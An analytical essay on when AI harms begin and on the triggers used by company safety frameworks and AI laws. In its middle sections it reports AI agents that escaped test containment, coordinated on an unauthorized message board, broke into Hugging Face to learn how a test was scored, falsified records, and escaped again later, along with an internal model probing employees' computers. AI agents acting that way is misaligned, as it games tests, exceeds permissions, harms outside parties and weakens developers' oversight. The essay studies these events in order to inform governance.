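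Developers could test part of Bostrom's argument before then. Before its employees began using Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic also tested a version of the model in which it had suppressed awareness of being tested. If such versions misbehave about as often as the originals, the falling scores are more trustworthy. If they misbehave much more often, some of the apparent progress comes from models recognizing tests.

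## Harm before a model is released

A model can cause harm before it is released, so leaving the strictest tests until just before release may be too late. Release does add risk. Before it, only the developer's staff and a few testers use the model, and they can switch it off. Afterward, millions of people use it, including some criminals, and if its weights are published, nobody can recall it.

A model has fewer users before release, but each use can be more likely to cause harm, and the harm can be more severe. Models in development may not have finished their safety training, as OpenAI notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Testers also switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. The number of uses can be large too, since a single test may involve tens of thousands of copies of a model.

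### METR's argument of January 2025

In January 2025, METR argued that testing a model just before release comes too late for some of the worst harms, because a powerful model can endanger people, including those who never use it, as soon as its developer has it. METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strict security long before anyone puts them to use. Pre-release crash tests work for cars because the main danger is to the people who buy them. METR thinks similar testing makes sense for AI if most of the danger comes from malicious customers or mass adoption.

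A trained model is a file of numbers, and a thief who copies the file can run the model without the developer's monitoring. METR therefore considers training harder to reverse than release. A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it from sale, but a thief can still take the file. METR's view is slightly overstated, because the developer can delete the file or lock it away if nobody has copied it yet, though few companies will want to delete a model that was so expensive to train.

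Employees could also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons. METR adds that the public probably doesn't want a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful AI. A misaligned model could sabotage research, copy itself to computers outside the company, or recruit human supporters through persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training, before the developer has decided to use the model for anything.

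METR wanted developers to keep testing models before release, which can keep customers from using a model for cybercrime or weapons. It also wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, and to secure each model against theft before developing a stronger one. It wanted them to tell the public more, because people can't prepare for capabilities they don't know about, though it admitted that secrecy gives some protection against thieves.

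These were warnings about what could happen. METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) added evidence that agents (copies of a model that work through a task on their own, using tools) often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks, although their judgment and reliability were significantly worse than human experts'.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a security test in which agents attack software with known flaws. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but its containment failed. Without any person telling them to, agents began exchanging messages, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers.

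In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorized message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

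The agents were trying to cheat on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many were impossible to solve as intended. The agents looked for another way to get a passing score, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scoring worked. They wanted to learn how to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include, so the attack gained them nothing.

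Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. Some refused to join, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent soon took part. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then continued after another agent posted "GO". Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this group effect.

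OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data, and gained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol put some private test data into a public dataset. Agents later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says these events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents had also hacked four other services, but does not name them. By late September, OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents in which agents being tested took unauthorized actions on the internet. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some of these incidents affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and that in some, agents leaked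 private images from ChatGPT users.

The incident harmed outsiders, but the known damage is small compared with that of Robodebt or the Dutch benefits scandal. It is good evidence that serious harm can begin before a model is released, but not that most harm does. It involved neither theft of a model nor misuse by an employee, so METR's argument about those two risks still rests on reasoning about what could happen.

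Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and for $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Two other companies learned only from Anthropic that Claude models had entered their systems during tests, according to a Chinese newspaper report, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026). Incident databases that depend on news coverage will miss such cases unless the developer discloses them.

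### Limits of the outside investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which they think cover just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded earlier incidents during training and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The team also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behavior, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

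The investigators could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI also removed some details of how it trained and used the model. This makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the model behaved as it did because it was unusually capable or because its training had made it unusually persistent.

There was far too much text for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reviewing. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, although the cases the team found were small experiments. The counts of agents and messages are probably close to correct, but the explanations of why agents acted as they did are less certain.

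METR took no payment from OpenAI, though the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from the published report. The investigators say that, apart from what they noted in the text, it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

### What release and scale do not explain

Capability helps explain the harm, because the agents found and combined previously unknown flaws in real software, which GPT-2 could not have done even in a laboratory. Release cannot explain it, since the main model was never released. Scale doesn't explain it either, because OpenAI describes that model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. But models of similar size can differ in both capability and propensity. OpenAI called the research model "highly persistent", and the agents behind most of the incident used an enormous amount of reasoning.

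Training appears to have strengthened these tendencies. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model and found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication had become more common as the run went on. Some of the cheating had earned rewards. A test at the end of training could have detected these tendencies, but by then agents had already been reaching the internet for weeks.

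The missing safeguards made a large difference too. OpenAI had not given the agents the instructions, surrounding software and monitoring that it uses in public products, and it had deliberately switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests. It later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate somewhat overstates how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI had improved its monitors after studying this incident.

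Even a hundredfold cut in each agent's chance of escaping may not be enough when a laboratory runs many agents. Suppose a test uses 20,000 agents and each has a 1 percent chance of escaping. On average, 200 escape. If safeguards cut the chance to 0.01 percent, the average falls to two, but there is still about an 86 percent chance that at least one escapes. That last figure holds only if the agents' chances are independent, which they would not be if all the agents faced the same flaw. In July, agents shared what they discovered with hundreds of others, so one escape could be nearly as bad as many.

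OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models become more capable. That is plausible, but it leaves out some ordinary management failures. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of what the team had seen, and the tests resumed. There would probably have been less damage if the model had been less capable, or if the company had acted on the first warning.

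### The two pauses in training

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, and it extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work covered. That is a substantial expense for a company competing with other developers, and it may explain why monitoring had been incomplete.

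On September 20, an agent escaped again. It didn't have permission to use the internet for its information-search task, but it sent questions to a public chatbot. The harm was slight, but the escape came a month after OpenAI announced its new protections, and OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for a second time. Kahn adds that the research organization Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

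Detection had improved much more than containment. According to 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the September escape, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. In July, eight days passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. A quick alarm limits how much an escaped agent can do, but it may come too late if the agent needs only ten minutes to cause harm.

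Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on October 23 that OpenAI had restarted training its most advanced models with internet access blocked. Before restarting, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new containment, and they found further ways to escape. Testing with the strongest models makes sense because containment that stops an older model may not stop a newer one.

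OpenAI kept its most advanced training on hold for four weeks while the public kept using ChatGPT as usual. The company evidently considered its unreleased models the more urgent danger. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

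### Whether testing and internal use count as deployment

Someone who thinks harm arises through deployment can reply that testing and internal use are deployment too. The agents in July had tools and tasks, and they ran on computers that turned out to have a route to the internet. And OpenAI adopted the remedy that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer in *AI as Normal Technology*, which is to strictly limit what a system can reach.

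The reply is right about access. If the agents had really been cut off from other systems, the same model with the same propensities could not have broken into Hugging Face. The reply also fits what happens when a developer's staff use a model for everyday work. After one model took misaligned actions in internal use, OpenAI says it restored the model to limited internal use with new monitoring. When OpenAI replayed some of those situations, the monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. In one of these, the model tried without success to get into other employees' computers, for no good reason.

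OpenAI also cited a case in which the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on one machine, but the command timed out. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the company had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since limited internal use resumed several weeks earlier. OpenAI said it had found and fixed gaps before giving more people access, and that deployment reveals behavior that earlier tests miss. This is a reasonable case for expanding access in small steps, but it means the first users and anyone whose systems the model can reach are part of the test.

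Counting training and testing as deployment concedes most of METR's point. Precautions then have to begin at those stages, and a decision not to release a model does not make it safe. Slow adoption by institutions is also no longer reassuring under this definition, because it did not protect Hugging Face from OpenAI's test, in which Hugging Face had not agreed to take part.

If every run of a model counts as deployment, almost any harm from AI will count as a harm of deployment, because developers learn what a model can do largely by running it. The claim that concern should follow deployment would then be true, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which systems to worry about. It is more useful to ask what a model can reach, what safeguards are on, and how many copies are running, and those questions apply before release as well as after. Theft is a problem even for this broad definition of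 deployment, since a thief can copy a finished model that its developer has left unused on a disk and deploy it somewhere else.

### When each kind of harm begins and peaks

A model can be stolen as soon as it is worth stealing, and theft probably matters most while the model is well ahead of anything the public can get. Once the developer publishes the parameters, no one needs to steal them. Misaligned action can also begin in training. The worst cases may come during internal use, when a model can have access to the developer's research and to its own successors. Lesser failures probably add up to more harm after release, because the model is used so much more.

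The public can't misuse a model before its release unless someone steals it and makes it available. Over-reliance can start with the developer's own staff. Anthropic's employees, for example, checked Mythos Preview less often because it was so reliable. The problem grows as more people depend on a system. Bias can enter a model during training, but it harms people only when someone uses the model's output to make decisions about them. The developer could do this itself, for example in hiring, but a welfare office or a bank can affect far more people.

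The last column of the table is a judgment based on these considerations, and it could be different for a very capable model or an unusually careless developer.

| Harm | Stage at which it can begin | Stage at which it is probably largest |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Training | Internal deployment, while the model is far ahead of public ones |
| Misaligned action | Training | Internal deployment for the worst cases, general release for the total |
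| Misuse by the public | Limited release, or earlier after a theft | General release, especially with open weights |
| Over-reliance | Internal deployment | General release with wide adoption |
| Bias in decisions | First use in decisions about people, possibly internal | General release with adoption by institutions that have authority over many people |

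## What company policies and laws use as their trigger

A rule about AI needs a trigger, some fact about a system or its developer that brings the rule into effect. The leading AI companies have mostly chosen capability. The European Union chose the role a system plays and added separate rules for models trained with a great deal of computing power. American states have combined computing power with the developer's revenue.

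*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve companies that published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The frameworks began as voluntary, but the reporting requirements in new laws increasingly refer to them. A trigger that a company chose for itself can therefore acquire some legal force.

### How a capability threshold works

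A company first describes a harm it wants to prevent and the ability a model would need to cause it, such as the ability to help a beginner make a known biological weapon. It then tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, the company must add safeguards it named in advance. Anthropic, which published its policy in September 2023, calls this an if-then commitment. Anthropic (2026) says it wanted a way to handle risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy but could emerge rapidly.

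Tests have to be frequent enough to catch a model before it passes the threshold. Anthropic's first policy therefore included a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing power, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. If effective computing power grows ninefold a year, an example figure from Anthropic's current policy, the margin lasts almost ten months. That is longer than the six months between tests that Anthropic adopted in October 2024. If progress becomes twice as fast, growth is 81-fold a year and the margin lasts less than five months, so a model could cross the threshold between two tests. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its 2024 update that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence.

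Test results may also be unclear. Anthropic found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, which is a sensible rule for one company but less useful for persuading others. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would help convince governments and competitors to act, and it concedes that its uncertainty made a weak case.

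### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, computer security, and AI's ability to improve itself. An area qualifies only if it could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021.

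These conditions exclude most of the harm that weak systems do. For example, welfare agencies made false accusations long before 2021, and a government can repay a debt it wrongly collected. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

Each area has two levels, High and Critical, which determine when safeguards must be ready. OpenAI must protect a High model against theft while developing it, and it must have safeguards against misuse before releasing a model that is High in biology or computer security. A model that is High in computer security also needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

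For self-improvement, a model is rated High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is rated Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be sustaining, for several months, a pace at which a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

The 2025 framework described no safeguards for Critical models and required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified some. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it judged GPT-6 Astra to be Critical, it also set out the safeguards it considered necessary. It released the model two days later. A company that writes a standard just as its own product needs to meet it has an incentive to write one the product can meet. But safeguards written years earlier might have been useless against Astra. According to eWeek's *OpenAI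 Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI said in August that its original framework, mostly written in December 2023, was out of date for systems that can hack on their own, and that it was preparing a new version.

OpenAI had already loosened the framework once. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". The 2025 version allowed the release of a high-risk model with suitable safeguards, and OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. OpenAI also changed the trigger for political manipulation from capability to use. It moved that harm out of the framework and said it would handle it through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used its models.

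### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI Safety Levels, each a package of safeguards for models of a given capability. It described the second and third levels in detail and left later ones largely undefined. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. A pre-2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* applied its conditions to storing a model as well as deploying it, because a thief could take a stored model.

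Anthropic first used the third level in May 2025, when it activated stronger protections against theft of its models and against their use to help with chemical and biological weapons. The company says the policy led it to develop these protections. That same month, it narrowed the theft standard so that it no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and gave up its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The current version, 3.4, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that the developer of any model able to replace scarce weapons experts make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal the model. Anthropic says it can't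 commit to following such recommendations alone. But it promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do research on the strongest models. This may be true, but every developer can use the same argument, and none can prove how a competitor would have responded to a pause. The new commitment is also weakest in a close race, when companies are most likely to skip precautions. But some of the safeguards that the old commitment implied for later levels might have been impossible for a single company to achieve. Anthropic cites a RAND study, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was not currently possible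 and would probably require help from the national security community.

In place of some fixed requirements, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover all its public models and some internal ones, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. A report needs outside review if it covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can also require a review of any report, though that review may stay private.

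The current policy also has thresholds for "capability or usage". The one for misalignment applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to act on their own and to deceive. A model could therefore cross this threshold without becoming more capable, if employees gave it more access. Anthropic expects the threshold to matter first inside AI companies, where systems could influence how their successors are trained, and later in governments. Of all the company triggers, this one comes closest to treating capability and deployment as joint causes of harm.

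Anthropic can still do more than its policy requires. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026, that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause is considerable evidence that the company will give up revenue for safety. But a voluntary decision is easier to reverse than a commitment, and pausing general release does not by itself limit how the company uses a model internally.

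### Different safeguards at different stages

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) also uses capability thresholds, called critical capability levels. Early-warning tests are supposed to show when a model is approaching one. Google DeepMind then reviews the argument that the model is safe before releasing it. For advanced AI research capabilities, the company also does this review for large-scale internal deployment, since a model that speeds up research can be dangerous even if it isn't released to the public.

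OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, sets out stages and requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before moving from one to the next. The table follows the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in closed-off environments | Isolation and monitoring |
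| Internal deployment | Everyday work by employees | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | General use by people and organizations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Researchers also sometimes use models on a larger scale than customers would. OpenAI gives the example of a team of 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow. The company keeps training offline and can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A person must give that order unless automatic monitoring has already stopped the work. When an agent escaped in September, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work after people began reviewing the alarm.

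A model loses much of its isolation when it is deployed internally. The models employees use can reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk, so it tests whether a model tries to get around restrictions and replays past coding work to see how the model behaves. After external release, there are more users and some of them want to do harm, so OpenAI also looks for suspicious patterns across accounts.

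This approach accounts for the fact that the same model needs different protection depending on what it can reach. Its main weakness is that OpenAI decides when a model moves to the next stage. An internal safety group may review the decision and a board committee oversees it, but both are part of OpenAI, which wants to use the model.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if people use it for certain purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing or decisions about public benefits, however simple the system is. Developers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public agencies must assess how the systems could affect people's rights before using them. An agency whose program profiles individuals can't avoid these duties by arguing that the program only prepares decisions for an employee.

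The Dutch childcare program would probably have counted as high-risk, since it learned from past applications and scored people for further checks. Robodebt's income averaging would probably not have been covered, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. So even a law based on use can fail to cover a very harmful system if it applies only to AI.

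The Act's bans on a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring, took effect in February 2025. Its rules for high-risk uses were due to follow in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2027 for systems such as benefits software and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives companies and agencies more time to prepare, but it postpones the part of the law that deals with harms already on record.

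The EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can try to show that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and the criteria include how many people and businesses use the model.

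The Act is less clear about models that stay inside a company. It exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but it also covers some systems that a developer puts into service for its own use. A model that helps employees write code every day could be exempt or covered, depending on how the Commission and the courts read those provisions.

### Computing power as a trigger

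A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A regulator can make this calculation before training starts, whereas a capability test requires a model that is at least partly trained.

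But the relation between computing power and danger changes over time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in three years with about 3.7 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. The count of training operations also leaves out the computing power a model uses when it runs, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did an enormous amount of reasoning.

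California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and submit to annual audits. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He argued in his veto message that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill's requirements did not depend on whether people used a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions, or with sensitive data.

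A better capability test would answer the criticism about small models, which is that size is a poor measure of capability. It would not answer the criticism about settings, which is that capability is the wrong trigger, or at least not enough. That second criticism is right about welfare software but weaker for the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent, since a stolen model can help with an attack whatever setting its developer intended. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but imposes lighter duties.

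### The state laws

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model above that threshold. Its main duties apply to those that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework explaining which capabilities they consider potentially catastrophic, how they test for them, and what they do if a model has them. California uses computing power and revenue to decide who is covered, then lets each company set its own capability thresholds. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes this as trusting companies to design their precautions while giving government bodies the power to check their claims.

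New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it uses the same $500 million revenue threshold and requires companies to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) reports that it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits matter because they let someone outside the company check whether it follows its published framework.

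A revenue threshold spares small companies the paperwork, but it can also exempt a new laboratory that has raised billions from investors and trained a very strong model before it has many customers. *Trust but Verify* lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape how California's law works.

SB 53 covers internal use. Large developers must explain how they manage the risk of catastrophe from models they use themselves, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight, and must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments. They must also describe how they protect unreleased models against theft, but the law lets them choose the level of protection. In July, Booth (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that no law governed the security of internal deployments.

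Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, but few events qualify. As Booth summarizes the laws, an incident counts only if it risks killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. California's text also covers theft of a model or loss of control over one, if either results in death or injury. It also covers a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

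The Hugging Face break-in injured no one, and its known cost was far below $1 billion. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents' behavior showed a greater risk of catastrophe, but Booth concludes that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the incident. The agents' behavior plainly fits the definition of loss of control in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a model evading its developer's controls. State laws still did not require a report because the damage was too small.

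Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, says the version the legislature first passed would have required disclosure, and he blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change. Even that version would have made a difference only if it had been in force in July 2026.

A high bar for reporting saves regulators from sorting through trivial reports, but it hides near misses. Suppose one escape in 1,000 leads to a catastrophe. A state that requires reports only of catastrophes would miss an average of 999 escapes before the first one. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses for this reason. A lower bar could cover any unauthorized access to an outside system. Such access is easy to define, and no one would have to estimate how many people might have died.

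### Proposals from late 2026

Two companies have proposed stricter laws that they would have to follow. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for limits on autonomous AI research that become stricter as autonomy, capability and risk increase. A planned release would trigger the testing, while the research limits would apply to work inside a company. For AI agents already in use, Microsoft proposes restricting each agent's access to what its task requires, with an outside control that can stop it in high-consequence systems.

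Government testing before release would give outsiders a say in what reaches the public. But testing by itself would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release the main model involved. Microsoft's proposal to share near misses, with legal protection for people who report them, would address that kind of case more directly.

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, suggests five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercially released models. He now also wants testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and limits on the speed of development to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. The last principle would control how fast the strongest models advance. Several of these measures could apply before release,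 so they would regulate how companies like his develop models as well as what they sell.

### Four cases

Four cases show where the triggers differ. The first is a program, trained on past applications, that a European welfare agency uses to flag possible benefits fraud. The second is a chatbot with a billion users whose model is below every company's threshold for dangerous capabilities. The third is a model with Critical hacking ability that a company offers to selected customers, and the fourth is a similar model that the company is still testing.

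The last three systems in the table belong to a developer with more than $500 million in revenue and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Any of them that have customers have some in Europe. "Frontier laws" means the state laws, with California's as the model.

| Trigger | Benefits-fraud program | Chatbot with a billion users | Cyber model on limited release | Unreleased cyber model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
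| OpenAI's capability levels | No | No | Yes | Yes, because it is Critical |
| Anthropic's threshold for reliance and access | No | Not for ordinary chat | If customers give it sensitive access | If staff rely on it and give it access |
| EU rules on high-risk uses | Yes, from December 2027 | Only in a listed use | Only in a listed use | No, while it is only under test |
| EU computing threshold | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear before release |
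| State frontier laws | No | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes, through the rules on internal use |
| State incident reports | No | Only for very severe events | Only for very severe events | Only for very severe events |

Only the rules on high-risk uses cover the benefits-fraud program. Lowering a capability threshold wouldn't realistically help, because a threshold low enough to include a simple scoring program would include most software. The rules on high-risk uses don't cover the unreleased model, because nobody is using it to make decisions about people. OpenAI's framework does cover it, because Critical safeguards apply during development. If the model reached only the High level, OpenAI would have to protect it against theft but could wait until release to add safeguards against misuse.

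Three of the rules in the table cover the chatbot, or could in a rare disaster. They apply because its model took a great deal of computing power to train, not because it has a billion users. They are mainly about catastrophes, so they would do little about the kind of emotional reliance that users developed on GPT-4o.

Other laws partly fill this gap. The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, but it was written before chatbots became popular and is awkward to apply to them. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Its trigger is the chatbot's purpose, so it can apply regardless of how capable the model is or how many users it has.

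Most of the rules apply most readily to the cyber model on limited release, because it is very capable, expensive to train and already available to outsiders. Its developer is also the most likely to be careful, since it has restricted access itself. By contrast, only one law covers the welfare agency, and it does not yet apply.

### The case for each trigger

Capability is the only trigger here that can require action before anyone has used a model in a dangerous way. A developer that knows its model can break into well-defended systems can act before a break-in happens and secure the model before anyone steals it. The trigger also applies from training through release, so a company can't avoid it by calling a deployment a test. People who object that capability tests are ambiguous can ask developers to assume a model has the dangerous capability when results are unclear, as Anthropic did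 with biology.

Supporters of computing thresholds can defend them as a first filter even if they accept that size does not measure danger. The number of operations is hard to dispute and known early, and regulators can use it to identify the few developers whose models need closer examination. Similarly, a tax authority uses income to decide whom to audit without claiming that every high earner has cheated. The threshold becomes a problem only if legislators treat everything below it as safe or leave it unchanged while training methods improve.

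A rule based on use protects people whom the other triggers don't cover, such as someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty score from a program that took little computing power to train. It can also require safeguards suited to each use, such as an appeals process at a welfare agency or clinical trials at a hospital. Legislators can base such a rule on evidence, since courts and inquiries have documented what goes wrong when officials trust bad software.

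Stages are useful triggers because somebody has to decide on each transition. A rule can require an outside check before a company gives employees access to a model or publishes its parameters. With open-weight models, that check has to come before publication. A stage trigger also lets researchers study a dangerous model in isolation without the safeguards needed for public use, as long as the isolation holds.

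Reliance and access are the hardest triggers to write into law, because a regulator would have to know what permissions an organization gives its AI systems and how closely staff check what those systems do. But companies already keep records of who can reach their servers and approve their payments, and they could do the same for AI agents. A rule could then cover any agent that can move large sums or change critical software without approval, however capable the agent is, from the day it is given that power.
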